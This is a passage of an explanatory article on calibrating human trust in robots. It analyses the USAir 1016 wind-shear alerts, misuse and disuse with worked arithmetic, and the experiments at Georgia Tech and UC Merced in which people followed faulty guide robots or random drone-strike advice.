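# Calibrating Trust in Robots: When People Trust a Robot More, or Less, Than Its Abilities Warrant

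## Trust, trustworthiness and the gap between them

Researchers in human–robot interaction study what makes people willing to depend on a robot, and whether that willingness matches what the robot can do. Their work grew out of older research on automation in cockpits, control rooms and factories, where operators sometimes switched off equipment that would have helped them and sometimes stopped monitoring equipment that needed supervision. Robots are now also used in hospitals, schools and homes, where most people who encounter them have no training in their limits.

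A person overtrusts a robot when they trust it more than it deserves for the task at hand, and undertrusts it when they trust it less. Trust calibration means raising or lowering trust to match the robot's trustworthiness, so more trust is not always better. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) write in *How Much Trust is Enough?* that designers once wanted to increase trust so that people would take up new technology, but now also have to deal with people who trust it too much.

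### USAir Flight 1016

*Trust in Robots* (2020), a survey by the roboticists Bing Cai Kok and Harold Soh, opens with a case of undertrust in an automatic warning system. On 2 July 1994 USAir Flight 1016, a DC-9 with 57 people aboard, flew into a thunderstorm while trying to land at Charlotte, North Carolina. The storm had produced a microburst, a column of sinking air that spreads outwards when it hits the ground. An aircraft crossing a microburst meets a headwind and, seconds later, a tailwind that reduces its lift. The aircraft crashed and 37 people died. In Kok and Soh's account, a wind-shear alert system on the ground issued three warnings, but the air traffic controller distrusted the system and transmitted only one, which the aircraft never received. They suggest that with more trust, the controller might have passed on all three and the crash might not have happened.

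The accident record supports only part of this. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, confirms in *Flight Into Terrain During Missed Approach* (1995) that wind sensors at the centre of the airfield and at its northeast and southeast boundaries had all gone into alert, and that the controller relayed only the northeast one. But that alert did reach the aircraft. The cockpit voice recorder picked it up on the crew's own frequency at 18:41:06, about ninety seconds before impact. The crew missed a broadcast to all aircraft that another controller made two seconds later on a different frequency. People may have confused the two messages early on. The Los Angeles Times' *Jet's Pilots Missed Wind-Shear Alert*, from August 1994, reported that the crew changed frequency just before the warning went out, while the news story *USAir Pilot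 Testifies He Was Warned of Danger*, from that September, reported that the first officer knew of wind shear in the area.

The controller's motive is harder to establish. In one paragraph of its analysis, the Board wrote that the controllers "chose to ignore the alarm". In the next, it wrote that the controller handling Flight 1016 did not know about the centre-field alert or that several sensors had alerted. These statements seem inconsistent, and if the second is right, he cannot have ignored the alerts out of distrust. None of the Board's eighteen findings mentions distrust. In its finding about the tower, the Board blamed inadequate procedures and a breakdown in communications. For instance, the supervisor called out loudly that visibility was down to one mile, but the controller testified that he did not hear it.

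Distrust would still have been understandable. In the spring of 1993, staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, exchanged messages about the Charlotte system's inaccurate wind reports, and a study after the crash found that obstacles sheltered two of its sensors. The Board nevertheless concluded that the system worked normally on the day of the crash, and it drew no link between the earlier complaints and the controller's actions.

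The Board also put the crew ahead of the tower. Three of its four probable causes are that the crew continued towards the storm, were slow to recognise the wind shear and then flew the escape badly. They had seen the storm on their own radar, and the captain had remarked on the "chance of shear" more than three minutes before impact. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* to the FAA says only that the crew "might have abandoned the approach" sooner, or might not have begun it, if they had been told of the severe weather. Creedy's *Whichever way you slice it* quotes a veteran pilot who counts about sixteen separate lapses, starting with the previous night's television forecast.

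The DC-9 also carried its own wind-shear detector, which raises the opposite worry, that pilots may trust a warning system too much. The detector stayed silent throughout. To reduce false alarms, its software made it less sensitive while the wing flaps were moving, as they were when the aircraft met the shear. The Board was concerned that repeated simulator sessions had taught USAir's pilots to rely on this detector. It did not establish that the crew of Flight 1016 were waiting for it, but the accident may have involved both overreliance on the detector and neglect of another alarm that was working.

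So Charlotte is a good example of useful warnings going unused, but whether it shows undertrust is doubtful. A recording can show what people did with a machine, but we usually have to infer what they thought of it.

### What trust is, and what it is not

Researchers have used the word "trust" for a belief, an attitude, a feeling, a willingness, a mutual understanding and the act of relying on a machine. Kok and Soh choose a three-part definition for its usefulness to engineers. First, trust arises only where there is uncertainty and the person has something to lose. Second, it is latent, meaning nobody can observe it directly, and multidimensional, meaning one number may not capture it. Third, what the robot has done changes the person's trust, which then affects whether the person relies on the robot.

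A nurse who sends medicines around a ward by delivery robot might start carrying the tray herself after the robot arrives late twice. An observer can see the late deliveries and the nurse carrying the tray, but has to infer the trust that connects them. A probabilistic graphical model suits this situation because it is a statistical model in which visible events depend on hidden quantities. A robot can use one to estimate a person's trust from their behavior and plan accordingly, though measuring trust well enough to do so is a problem in itself.

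Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Most of the field uses this definition. Rezaei Khavas (2021), in *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, compares it with a rival definition of trust as a belief about how the other party will act, and finds that in both, the robot's behaviour affects the person's interests and the person stands to lose something.

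Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the robot: how well it can and will do what the person depends on it for. In Kok and Soh's diagram, trust is calibrated when it matches the robot's trustworthiness, and a mismatch is either overtrust or undertrust. Trust and trustworthiness can change independently. An overnight software update, for example, can make a robot much better or much worse without changing its users' trust.

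The words "can and will" cover both parts of a scheme Rezaei Khavas describes, which divides trust into performance (whether the robot is reliable and capable) and morality (whether it is sincere and ethical). Automation researchers studied performance almost exclusively, on the grounds that machines have no motives and cannot betray anyone. That argument is weaker for a home robot, because the company or person controlling it has motives even if the robot has none. A household can judge correctly how well the robot cleans but still be wrong about where its camera footage goes.

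Reputation differs from both trust and trustworthiness because it includes other people's opinions. A hotel's cleaning robot may have an excellent reputation among the staff, but a porter it once knocked over may still not trust it.

The most useful distinction is between trust and reliance. Reliance is the observable act of depending on the robot, such as following it or leaving it unsupervised. Lee and See point out that reliance comes in degrees, since an operator can use one mode of a machine and not another, or use it while occasionally checking its output. Trust is only one of several causes of reliance. A patient who does not trust a lifting robot may still use it because no nurse is free, and a pilot who trusts an alarm may miss it under a heavy workload. Researchers who define trust as the act of relying cannot describe these cases, and they would have to call the Charlotte controller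 distrustful regardless of what he knew.

### Misuse, disuse and the point at which relying pays

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley supplied the standard names for unsuitable reliance. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which shows up in poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help. They traced much disuse to false alarms, which they blamed particularly on designers who forget how rare the danger is. Suppose a hazard occurs on one landing in a thousand, and an alarm catches it every time but also sounds on 1% of safe landings. A thousand landings then produce about eleven alarms, only one of them real, so pilots who learn from experience will conclude that the alarm is nearly always wrong.

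Authors differ on whether trust belongs in the definitions of misuse and disuse. Lee and See define both by the failure itself. Misuse is when people violate the assumptions on which the automation depends, and disuse is when they reject its capabilities. Rezaei Khavas defines misuse as the result of overtrust and disuse as the result of undertrust. These definitions are tidier, but they assume a cause that investigators need to establish. At Charlotte, using them would mean wrongly blaming miscalibrated trust if the controller did not see the alerts.

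Arithmetic helps to show when reliance is a mistake. Suppose that following a robot gains a person 10 when the robot is right and loses them 40 when it is wrong, and that ignoring the robot gains and loses nothing. If the robot is right with probability *p*, the average result of following it is

10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) = 50*p* − 40.

This is zero when *p* is 0.8, so the robot is worth following only if it is right more than 80% of the time. In general, the threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, here 40/50, so the robot has to be more reliable when an error would cause a larger loss.

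Now suppose the robot is right 70% of the time but the user believes it is right 95% of the time. The user expects each decision to follow it to yield an average of 50 × 0.95 − 40 = +7.5, but the actual average is 50 × 0.70 − 40 = −5. This is the familiar kind of overtrust, in which the user underestimates how often the robot fails.

*Overtrust in the Robotic Age*, by Alan Wagner, Jason Borenstein and Ayanna Howard (2018), defines overtrust more broadly, as misunderstanding the risk of an action. A person can underestimate the chance that the robot will make a mistake, the loss if it does, or both. Consider a user who knows that the robot is right only 70% of the time but thinks an error loses them 5 when it loses them 40. Their threshold for following the robot is 5/15, or 33%. The robot is right far more often than that, so they follow it, expecting an average gain of 5.5 each time, but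 they too get −5 on average.

| True reliability | Believed reliability | Believed loss | User's threshold | User expects from following | User's choice | True average from following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 40 | 80% | +7.5 | follows | −5 |
| 70% | 70% | 5 | 33% | +5.5 | follows | −5 |
| 70% | 95% | 5 | 33% | +9.25 | follows | −5 |
| 95% | 70% | 40 | 80% | −5 | ignores | +7.5 |
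| 95% | 85% | 40 | 80% | +2.5 | follows | +7.5 |

The broader definition fits trust understood as readiness to depend. A user who underestimates the loss from a failure has an accurate opinion of the robot but is still readier to depend on it than its abilities warrant. Telling this user that the robot fails three times in ten would not help, because they already know that and need to learn how much they could lose when it fails.

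The last two rows of the table show undertrust. A user who thinks a 95% robot is a 70% robot ignores it and gives up 7.5 on average each time. A user who thinks the same robot is an 85% robot also undertrusts it, but the error does no harm here because 85% is still above the threshold. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes calibrated trust as trust that corresponds exactly to a system's capabilities, reflected in the absence of misuse and disuse. Calibrated trust should prevent both when people also understand the stakes. But the absence of misuse and disuse is weak evidence of calibration, because a badly wrong belief can be on the correct side of the threshold and go unnoticed until the stakes change.

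The example also assumes that people lose nothing by doing without the robot, which is often false. If a person who ignores the robot loses 10 on average, because they are lost or cannot do the job alone, then following it is better whenever 50*p* − 40 is greater than −10. This is true when *p* is above 60%, so the 70% robot is now worth following. An observer who sees someone follow a mediocre robot therefore cannot call it overtrust without knowing what else the person could have done. The same difficulty comes up again with the people who followed an unreliable guide robot in a simulated fire.

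### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use the terms calibration and resolution to describe how well trust fits a machine's capabilities. Calibration, in their narrower sense, is the match between a person's level of trust and the machine's level of capability. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. For example, a user might rate their trust in three robots at 72, 75 and 78 out of 100 when the robots' true reliabilities are 50%, 75% and 99%. The average rating is about right, but the ratings are of little use for choosing among the robots.

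Specificity is how closely a person's trust is tied to a particular part of the robot or a particular moment. Functional specificity means trusting each function separately, for example trusting a robot's steering but not its speech recognition. Temporal specificity means that trust changes as the robot's capability changes over time and between situations.

Specificity can be more useful than an accurate overall opinion. Suppose the 70% robot is right 95% of the time in empty corridors and 45% of the time in crowded ones, and a user meets both equally often. A user who always follows it averages +7.5 in empty corridors and −17.5 in crowded ones, or −5 overall. A user who knows only the 70% figure ignores the robot everywhere and scores 0. A user who knows the difference follows the same robot only in empty corridors and averages +3.75 overall.

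The ground system at Charlotte had a similar structure. Its developers expected this interim version to detect 62% of microbursts, with a 7% probability of false alerts. If the 7% refers to the share of alerts that turn out to be false, about 93 alerts in 100 would be correct, but silence was weak evidence of safety because the system would miss 38 microbursts in 100. No single level of trust in the system fits both its alerts and its silence. USAir's training drew some distinctions of this kind. It gave pilots a table of cues in which an alert of less than 20 knots meant a medium probability of a microburst, and it told them to raise their estimate when several cues appeared together. Under that scheme, the two alerts that the tower did not pass on might have mattered, though the crew already had other cues that the table rated as high.

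Researchers have adopted more terms since 2004, and a review of work on "appropriate trust" by Mehrotra et al. (2024) had to deal with calibrated, warranted and justified trust as neighbouring terms. Lee himself has helped raise a more basic objection. In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2023) argue that research on calibration treats trust as one person's estimate of a machine with fixed properties, and so neglects cooperation and the whole system's ability to recover from trouble. They want designers to support a continuing process in which the automation responds to the people working with it. The objection is fair for robots that adapt to their users, because their capability in a task partly depends on how the user behaves. But calibration is still necessary, because a person deciding whether to follow a robot down a corridor needs to know roughly how often it is right.

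### What moves trust apart from ability

People's trust in a robot depends on more than its performance. If they had only performance to go on, and saw enough of it, their trust would tend to settle near the right level. Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir (2015), in a review also titled *Trust in Automation*, sorted the influences on trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which varies with culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on external circumstances, such as workload and the difficulty and risk of the task, and on the person's mood, capacity for attention, knowledge of the subject and confidence in their own skill. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system. Following later work, *More Than a Feeling* splits learned trust into initial learned trust, formed before any use, and dynamic learned trust,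 which changes during use.

Only dynamic learned trust is based directly on how the particular robot behaves. The other kinds of trust can be high or low before the robot has moved. Two people who watch the same demonstration may start with very different levels of trust because one of them trusts machines in general, and the same person may rely more on a robot at the end of a night shift than at the start, even though the robot hasn't changed.

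Researchers measure the general tendency with questionnaires, which are easy to misread. Beltrão and colleagues surveyed 711 people about police use of facial recognition and 227 about payment by face, after showing each group a short video. They wanted to turn scores on a nine-item trust scale into verbal categories, and they proposed that "I trust it completely" may signal overtrust and that the lowest answers may signal undertrust. Such answers are a reasonable prompt for designers to look more closely, but they can't establish overtrust or undertrust because the study didn't measure how well the technology worked. Complete trust may be warranted if a system is nearly faultless, while even moderate trust is too much if the system is bad. They do insist that scores need interpretation in context.

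The best-known attempt to compare the influences on trust is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, by Peter Hancock, Deborah Billings, Kristin Schaefer and colleagues (2011). They collected 29 studies of trust in robots. Ten of these provided 69 usable correlations between trust and the factors studied, with an average of *r* = 0.26. Eleven experiments provided 47 more effects, with an average of *d* = 0.71, where *d* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. They grouped the factors by whether they concerned the robot, the environment or the person. The robot's characteristics, especially its performance, had the strongest association with trust. The environment, including the task and the team, had a moderate association, and there was little evidence that the person's characteristics had any effect.

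A correlation of 0.26 corresponds to about 7% of the variation in trust. A *d* of 0.71 is a larger effect. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the higher-trust condition trusts the robot more than about three quarters of the people in the other condition. But experimenters choose how strongly to vary a factor, and comparing a robot that fails constantly with one that never fails will produce a large effect, even if the effect is small in ordinary use. With so few studies, the weak result for personal characteristics could also mean that hardly anyone had studied them well.

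Later evidence points that way. Hancock, Theresa Kessler, Alexandra Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Trust in Robots*, repeated the analysis on a larger set of studies and found that factors in all three groups, including the person, significantly influenced trust. The review *Human–Robot Interaction in Indoor Mobile Robotics* still repeats the original ranking, with the robot most important, then the environment, then the human. It is safer to read that order as a summary of what experimenters had varied by 2011.

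A more serious limit of both meta-analyses is that they concern what raises or lowers trust, and a factor can do either without bringing trust closer to what a robot's abilities warrant. If users rated every robot exactly 20 points above its real reliability, their trust would correlate perfectly with performance, yet they would overtrust every robot. The strong association between robot performance and trust is mildly good news about resolution, since trust does seem to respond to what robots do, but it doesn't show whether the level of trust is right.

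Experience corrects some of these errors but not others. Lee and See note that people often learn what automation can do only by relying on it. A user who thinks a robot is right 70% of the time when it is actually right 95% of the time leaves it switched off, sees none of its successes and has no reason to change their mind. Overtrust in a robot that fails three times in ten should not last long, because the chance of ten uses without a failure is under 3%. Overtrust can last longer when failures are rare but serious. If a success gains 10 and a failure loses 1,990, the threshold for relying on the robot is 99.5%, and following one that is right 99% of the time loses an average of 10 per use. Yet about 60% of its users will see no failure in their first fifty uses.

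## Emergency guide robots that people followed into danger

People who have never seen a robot fail have some excuse for trusting it too much. Roboticists at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) tested people without that excuse. They let participants watch a robot get lost, then staged a fire and recorded whether the participants would follow the same robot out of the building.

The team originally wanted to know whether people would trust such a robot enough. Evacuating a building can be slow. Wagner (2021) notes in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, some people were still at their desks six hours into the evacuation. Exit signs can't adapt when smoke blocks a stairwell. A mobile robot with current information might do better, but only if people followed it.

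### A staged fire and a robot that had got lost

*In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016) describes an experiment that Paul Robinette ran for his doctorate with Wenchen Li, Robert Allen, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner. The team recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, who did not know the study's real purpose. Each was asked to follow a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. In the conference room, the volunteers filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article.

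While the conference room door was closed, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. They could also leave through the doorway they had come in by, which was marked with exit signs.

The team's paper, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), reports that all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had watched it perform poorly a few minutes earlier. Robinette had expected those who had seen it get lost to ignore it.

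All 26 people followed the robot, and chance can't explain that result even though the sample is small. If only half of all people would follow such a robot, the odds of 26 in a row doing so would be one in 67 million. The sample is much less useful for measuring the effect of the robot's earlier mistake. Everyone followed the robot whether or not it had got lost earlier, so the mistake may have lowered people's trust a good deal without changing anyone's route. Also, only 13 people had seen the mistake. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot after seeing it get lost, everyone in a group of 13 would follow it about 5% of the time.

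The other 16 volunteers took part in small follow-up studies in which the robot failed in different ways. For several people, it stopped moving during the first task, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. For six people, it pointed to a dark room during the emergency, with a couch partly blocking the doorway. According to Gizmodo, a technology news site, two of the six squeezed past the couch into the room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers came to get them, and two left by the emergency exit. All six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again.

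Everyone followed the robot in the main experiment, but not in the whole study. Robinette told R&D World (2016) that of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot's instructions, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit. Excluding the 26 people in the main experiment and the six in one follow-up condition leaves ten in the other follow-up conditions. Nine of them followed the robot and one left by the marked exit.

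Whether following the robot was a mistake depends on the alternative. In the main experiment, the volunteers could reasonably believe that the robot's route was safer, because there was smoke in the hallway they had come in through and a machine labelled as an emergency guide was pointing to a different exit. Going into the dark room is harder to defend, since nobody could see an exit there. The clearest evidence of overtrust comes from four of the six people in that situation: two who went in anyway, and two who stood waiting and would have been in trouble in a real fire.

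### Virtual mazes where people gave up on the robot

The same group had already found nearly the opposite in computer simulations. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes two experiments run before the staged fire but published after it. The researchers recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to find the way out of a simulated office building laid out like a maze.

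Participants played two rounds, and before each one they chose whether to have a robot guide them. One robot led straight to the exit in about 30 seconds. Another wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it. A third went directly to a corner with no exit and stopped. Each robot behaved the same way in both rounds, though participants had no way of knowing it would.

In the bonus version, 106 participants could each earn a dollar, which began to shrink after 30 seconds and reached zero after 90. In the emergency version, the researchers asked 129 participants to act as they would in a real emergency. They told participants that they would survive only if they got out within 60 seconds, and that about half of people survived without a robot. The table shows what participants who had used the robot in the first round did in the second. In each version, 30 of these participants had used the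 efficient robot and 60 had used one of the faulty robots.

| Version | Robot in round one | Used it again | Said they trusted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | Efficient | 83% | 80% |
| Bonus | Faulty | 70% | 40% |
| Emergency | Efficient | 97% | 90% |
| Emergency | Faulty | about 50% | about 35% |

In the emergency version, a single failure made about half of the users give up on the robot, which was sensible. A person who starts by treating every reliability between 0 and 100% as equally likely should, after seeing the robot fail once, put its chance of succeeding next time at one in three, by Laplace's rule of succession. Half of people supposedly got out unaided, so the robot now offered a worse chance of escape. Using it again was not always a sign of overtrust, because many of those who did had other motives. Thirteen of the thirty or so said they were curious.

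It made no difference whether the robot had wandered or had stopped in the wrong place. The researchers concluded that people respond to a failure in the same way whatever its type. But in the emergency version both failures normally meant running out of time, so people may have been responding to that result.

People also have to notice a failure before it can change their minds, and some failures were hard to notice. In pilot tests, one robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes before realising anything was wrong. The researchers dropped this and three other kinds of failure because people took too long to recognise them or never did.

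### Danger, authority and who makes the decision

People abandoned a faulty robot on a screen but followed one through smoke. Robinette and colleagues discuss this contradiction and admit that they can't tell which setting better predicts behaviour in a real fire.

Knowing that a lot is at stake does not by itself make people follow a robot. In the mazes, 85% of people accepted help from a robot they knew nothing about when they were playing for a dollar, but only 70% did when they were playing for survival. Many of those playing for survival said that they did not want to put their lives in the hands of a machine, and people in that condition also gave up on a faulty robot more readily. Fear might still make people follow, since Wagner describes people in an emergency as tense, confused and pliable, and as likely to react to a robot without considering how well it performs. People playing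 the mazes at home presumably felt little fear, and the volunteers in the smoke may not have felt much either. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists the explanations that the team considered, including that participants knew they weren't in any real danger.

The team's preferred explanation was that, under time pressure, the robot may have become an "authority figure". Its label probably helped. One reader commenting on a blog post about the experiment by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (Schneier, 2016), objected that leading people to a conference room was plainly not the main purpose of something called an emergency guide robot. On this view, volunteers saw the robot fail at a side job and then trusted it with the job it was built for.

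This objection partly reconciles the two sets of results. In the mazes, the robot failed to find the exit, which was what people needed it to do next. In the building, the researchers could discourage people from following the robot only by having it make errors during the emergency. In both settings, people seem to have held a failure against the robot when it happened in the task at hand. Lee and See would call this functional specificity. It is often useful, but here it was probably misplaced, because a robot that can't find a conference room may well have a bad map of the building, and it would need the same map in a fire.

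Participants in the mazes also had to stop and think, because they had to say whether they trusted the robot and then choose whether to use it again. In the building, the robot was already pointing when the door opened, so ignoring it took more deliberation than following it.

People might also follow the robot because it spares them from choosing a route and being responsible if it turns out badly. The staged fire can't separate this motive from respect for authority, since either would lead people to follow the robot. To tell the two apart, researchers need a task in which the person hears the robot's opinion but still has to make the decision.

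### Virtual fires and shootings at UC Merced

A much larger study addresses some of these doubts. Researchers at the University of California, Merced published it in *Computers in Human Behavior*, and news outlets covered it in December 2026. *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026), in the local Turlock Journal, reported that nearly three in five people followed the robots. 홍 (2026) gave a fuller account in *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*, for the South Korean news site Insight.

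About 300 students took part in a virtual reality experiment set in a copy of the researchers' real laboratory, down to the red stapler on a desk. The researchers staged either a fire or a shooting. In the fire, a device around the participant's neck gave off the smell of smoke, and a heater blew warm air. In the shooting, participants heard screams and breaking glass that the researchers had recorded.

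A robot guided each participant through the building, took a wrong turn twice and admitted its mistake. When the emergency began, the robot announced it and told the participant to follow. 홍 reports that 59% did so, walking past a safe exit or hiding place towards the flames or gunfire. When the robot was humanoid, 69% followed, compared with 49% when it looked less like a person. Participants who already liked robots were more likely to follow. When the robot's power went off and the guidance stopped, every participant escaped or hid.

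*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), an earlier description of the simulations, shows how obvious the danger could be. In the fire, virtual bystanders collapsed in the smoke as the robot led the participant past them. In the shooting, the robot made another navigation error after the attack started, stopping at the end of a hallway and then turning back. In both scenarios, it led people away from clearly marked exits.

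The Merced robot led people towards the threat, so they lacked the best excuse available to the Georgia Tech volunteers, who could have thought their robot was leading them away from the smoke. The shutdown result matters even more. All the participants got to safety once the robot stopped, so they had a nearly certain alternative to following it. The robot would have had to be almost perfect to be worth following, and it had already gone wrong twice. Participants also can't have been relying on it because they were lost, or because they didn't care what happened to them in the simulation.

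Even so, 41% of people at Merced refused to follow, whereas nobody refused in Georgia Tech's main experiment. The difference is probably due to how visible the danger was. When the Georgia Tech robot pointed to a dark room, only two of six people went in. People seem able to overrule a robot when they can see that it is wrong, although more than half of those at Merced did not.

A sample of 300 also allows comparisons that the Georgia Tech experiment could not support. If equal numbers of people met each robot, as the overall figure of 59% suggests, the 20-point gap between the robots has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The true effect could be modest or very large, but it is unlikely to be zero. The robot's shape changed how many people followed it, which matters for calibration because a humanlike shape is no evidence that a robot can find the way out. The next section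 discusses why a humanlike form raises people's expectations.

The researchers explain this behavior less by authority than by companionship. They argue that severe stress narrows what people notice and strengthens their instinct to stay close to others, which becomes dangerous when they regard a fallible machine as a well-meaning companion. The humanoid result and the finding about people who like robots both fit this explanation, but neither proves it. People may also think a humanoid is smarter, and those who like robots may think more highly of robots' abilities.

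Colin Holbrook, a cognitive scientist at UC Merced, has also described a study in which the robot told people to stay where they were. According to UC Merced, more than half of them delayed leaving because of it. These participants had no moving guide to follow, so a habit of walking behind a leader can't explain the delay.

### Random advice about drone strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), including Wagner from the Georgia Tech team, used a task that involved no walking. They reminded people that mistakes could mean the suffering and death of children, then asked them to play someone deciding whether to launch a drone strike.

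In each of the 12 rounds, the participant saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. After a robot agreed or disagreed, the participant answered again, rated their confidence again, and decided whether to fire a missile. Participants did not find out whether they had been right.

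The robot had introduced itself as a machine programmed to process images, and had said that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was the participant's. In fact, its advice was random, and it disagreed with the participant half the time.

In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants changed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed and kept it in 98.8% of the cases where it agreed. When the robot disagreed, their final decision about the missile was the opposite of what their first answer implied in 61.9% of cases. Participants' first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but after the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell to 53.8%, barely better than chance. UC Merced's announcement, *Study* (2024), reported that about two-thirds of people let the robot change their minds, but the percentages in the first experiment are shares of decisions,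 not people.

Because the robot disagreed at random, about 72% of the answers it challenged should have been correct. For accuracy to end up at 53.8%, participants must have abandoned roughly 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones. They evidently had some sense of which answers were doubtful, but they still gave up more than half of their correct ones in response to random disagreement.

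This is overtrust by definition, since the robot's advice was worthless. When two observers who make independent errors disagree about a yes-or-no question, the one who is right more often is more likely to be correct. A participant who was right 72% of the time should therefore have given way only to a robot that was right more often than that. But participants did not know they were this accurate, and their average confidence was 55 out of 100. Those who kept their answer after a disagreement had an average initial confidence of 66, compared with 49 for those who switched. Some of the apparent overtrust in the robot may have been a lack of confidence in their own judgment.

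Holbrook and colleagues also tried to find out whether people were deferring to the robot as an authority or thought it was competent. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their answers more often when it disagreed, which suggests that belief in its competence was at least part of the reason. The evidence is weaker because participants gave these ratings after the task, when anyone who had repeatedly changed their answers to match the robot's had a motive for deciding that it was intelligent.

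The results are mixed on whether people were handing responsibility to the robot. Those who switched to its answer were no more confident at the end (48.4) than at the start (48.9). They gave way without being convinced, as people might if they mainly wanted someone else to decide. But participants still had to order the strike themselves, and they did not act as though the robot had relieved them of blame. They were less willing to change their minds when they had first seen civilians than when they had first seen enemies, which implies they still felt some reluctance to kill.

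Half of the participants dealt with a life-sized humanoid in the room and half with a projection of one on a screen, and both had about the same influence. In a second experiment, which used virtual robots, the most humanlike one earned only modestly more trust than the least humanlike. This effect was weaker than the 20-point gap in the virtual emergencies, perhaps because a person choosing between two answers on a screen has less use for a companion than someone running from a fire.

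### Whether following measures trust

The maze experiments provide the best numbers on how often people follow a robot without trusting it, because Robinette and colleagues recorded both what people did and whether they said they trusted the robot. Of the 42 people in the bonus version who went back to a faulty robot, 20 did not say they trusted it, compared with about a third in the emergency version. In the second round, the correlation between using the robot and reporting trust in it was 0.42 in the bonus version and 0.75 in the emergency version, where 1 would mean that the two always go together. Following seems to be a better sign of trust when people believe they have something serious to lose, but even then, counting every follower as trusting would overestimate trust in a faulty robot.

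Obedience to the experimenter is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. The Georgia Tech researchers had asked the volunteers to follow the robot to the conference room, and some may have assumed that the instruction still applied. The team acknowledged that volunteers may have followed out of politeness or because they thought they had to in order to finish the experiment. Another of Schneier's readers suggested that the robot was standing in for the person who had told them to follow it. Someone who thinks this way may have no opinion of the robot and instead trust the university to keep them safe.

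The UC Merced shutdown only partly rules out the possibility that participants followed the robot because they thought the study required it. It shows that they wanted to reach safety and could do so, but a student who believed they had to follow the robot would also have run for the exit once there was no robot to follow. The Merced protocol also separated the robot from the people running the study. The robot told participants that its software was separate from the program that picked the buildings and events, which gave them less reason to think it knew what was coming. The drone task went further, because the robot told people that it might be wrong and that the choice was theirs, so following its instructions would have meant deciding for themselves.

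No experiment can remove the suspicion completely, since participants know that ethics committees do not let researchers put people in real fires. But the suspicion does not explain the difference between the humanoid and the other robot, because both groups were in a study run by the same university and had the same reasons to be polite to the experimenters. Something about the robot must have made 20% more of the participants follow the humanoid, even if they followed it out of liking or courtesy and not because they believed it knew the way.

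Schneier asked how the robot would rank against human guides, such as someone in protective gear, a businesswoman or a visibly panicking student. If just as many people would follow a human guide who had got lost twice, the results apply to guides in general rather than to robots in particular.

The reliance on students is a weakness even in the larger sample, because the 300 people at Merced were students too. It may explain part of the contrast between the staged fire and the mazes. The maze participants, who gave up on a faulty robot, were about 31 years old on average and came from a broader population. The Georgia Tech team considered whether younger people at a university are more trusting of technology. Comparing the two experiments can't rule this out, because they differed in both setting and participants.

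Later work has used a larger sample. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) describes a physical experiment in which researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning and a robot offered to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% of the 112 participants, some alone and some in groups, followed it. This makes it hard to dismiss the behavior of the original 26 participants as a fluke. However, the study compared individuals with groups and tested two ways of guiding people, so it is better evidence of people's willingness to follow a robot than of their willingness to forgive one.

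People may also behave differently in a virtual reality headset. To test this, *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* recreated a physical evacuation experiment in virtual reality, again with a fire alarm and a robot that tried to lead people past nearby exits to a distant one. People's choice of exit, the time they took and their trust in the robot were all close to those in the real building. An early report from the shooting simulations, *Investigating human robot overtrust during crises* (2023), likewise concludes that participants took the crisis seriously. So people in the mazes probably abandoned their robots less because the setting was simulated than because of the choice they faced there, or because they felt so little sitting at a computer.

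But even if people behave the same way in a headset as in a staged alarm, they may behave differently in a real fire. Wagner argues that researchers cannot assume laboratory results will carry over, and that they have to check simulations against real robots in conditions as close as possible to a real emergency. He knew of only one other physical robot that had been tested on human evacuees. It came from a different research group and persuaded about 12% of the evacuees to follow it.

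## Humanoid and talking robots that seem more able than they are

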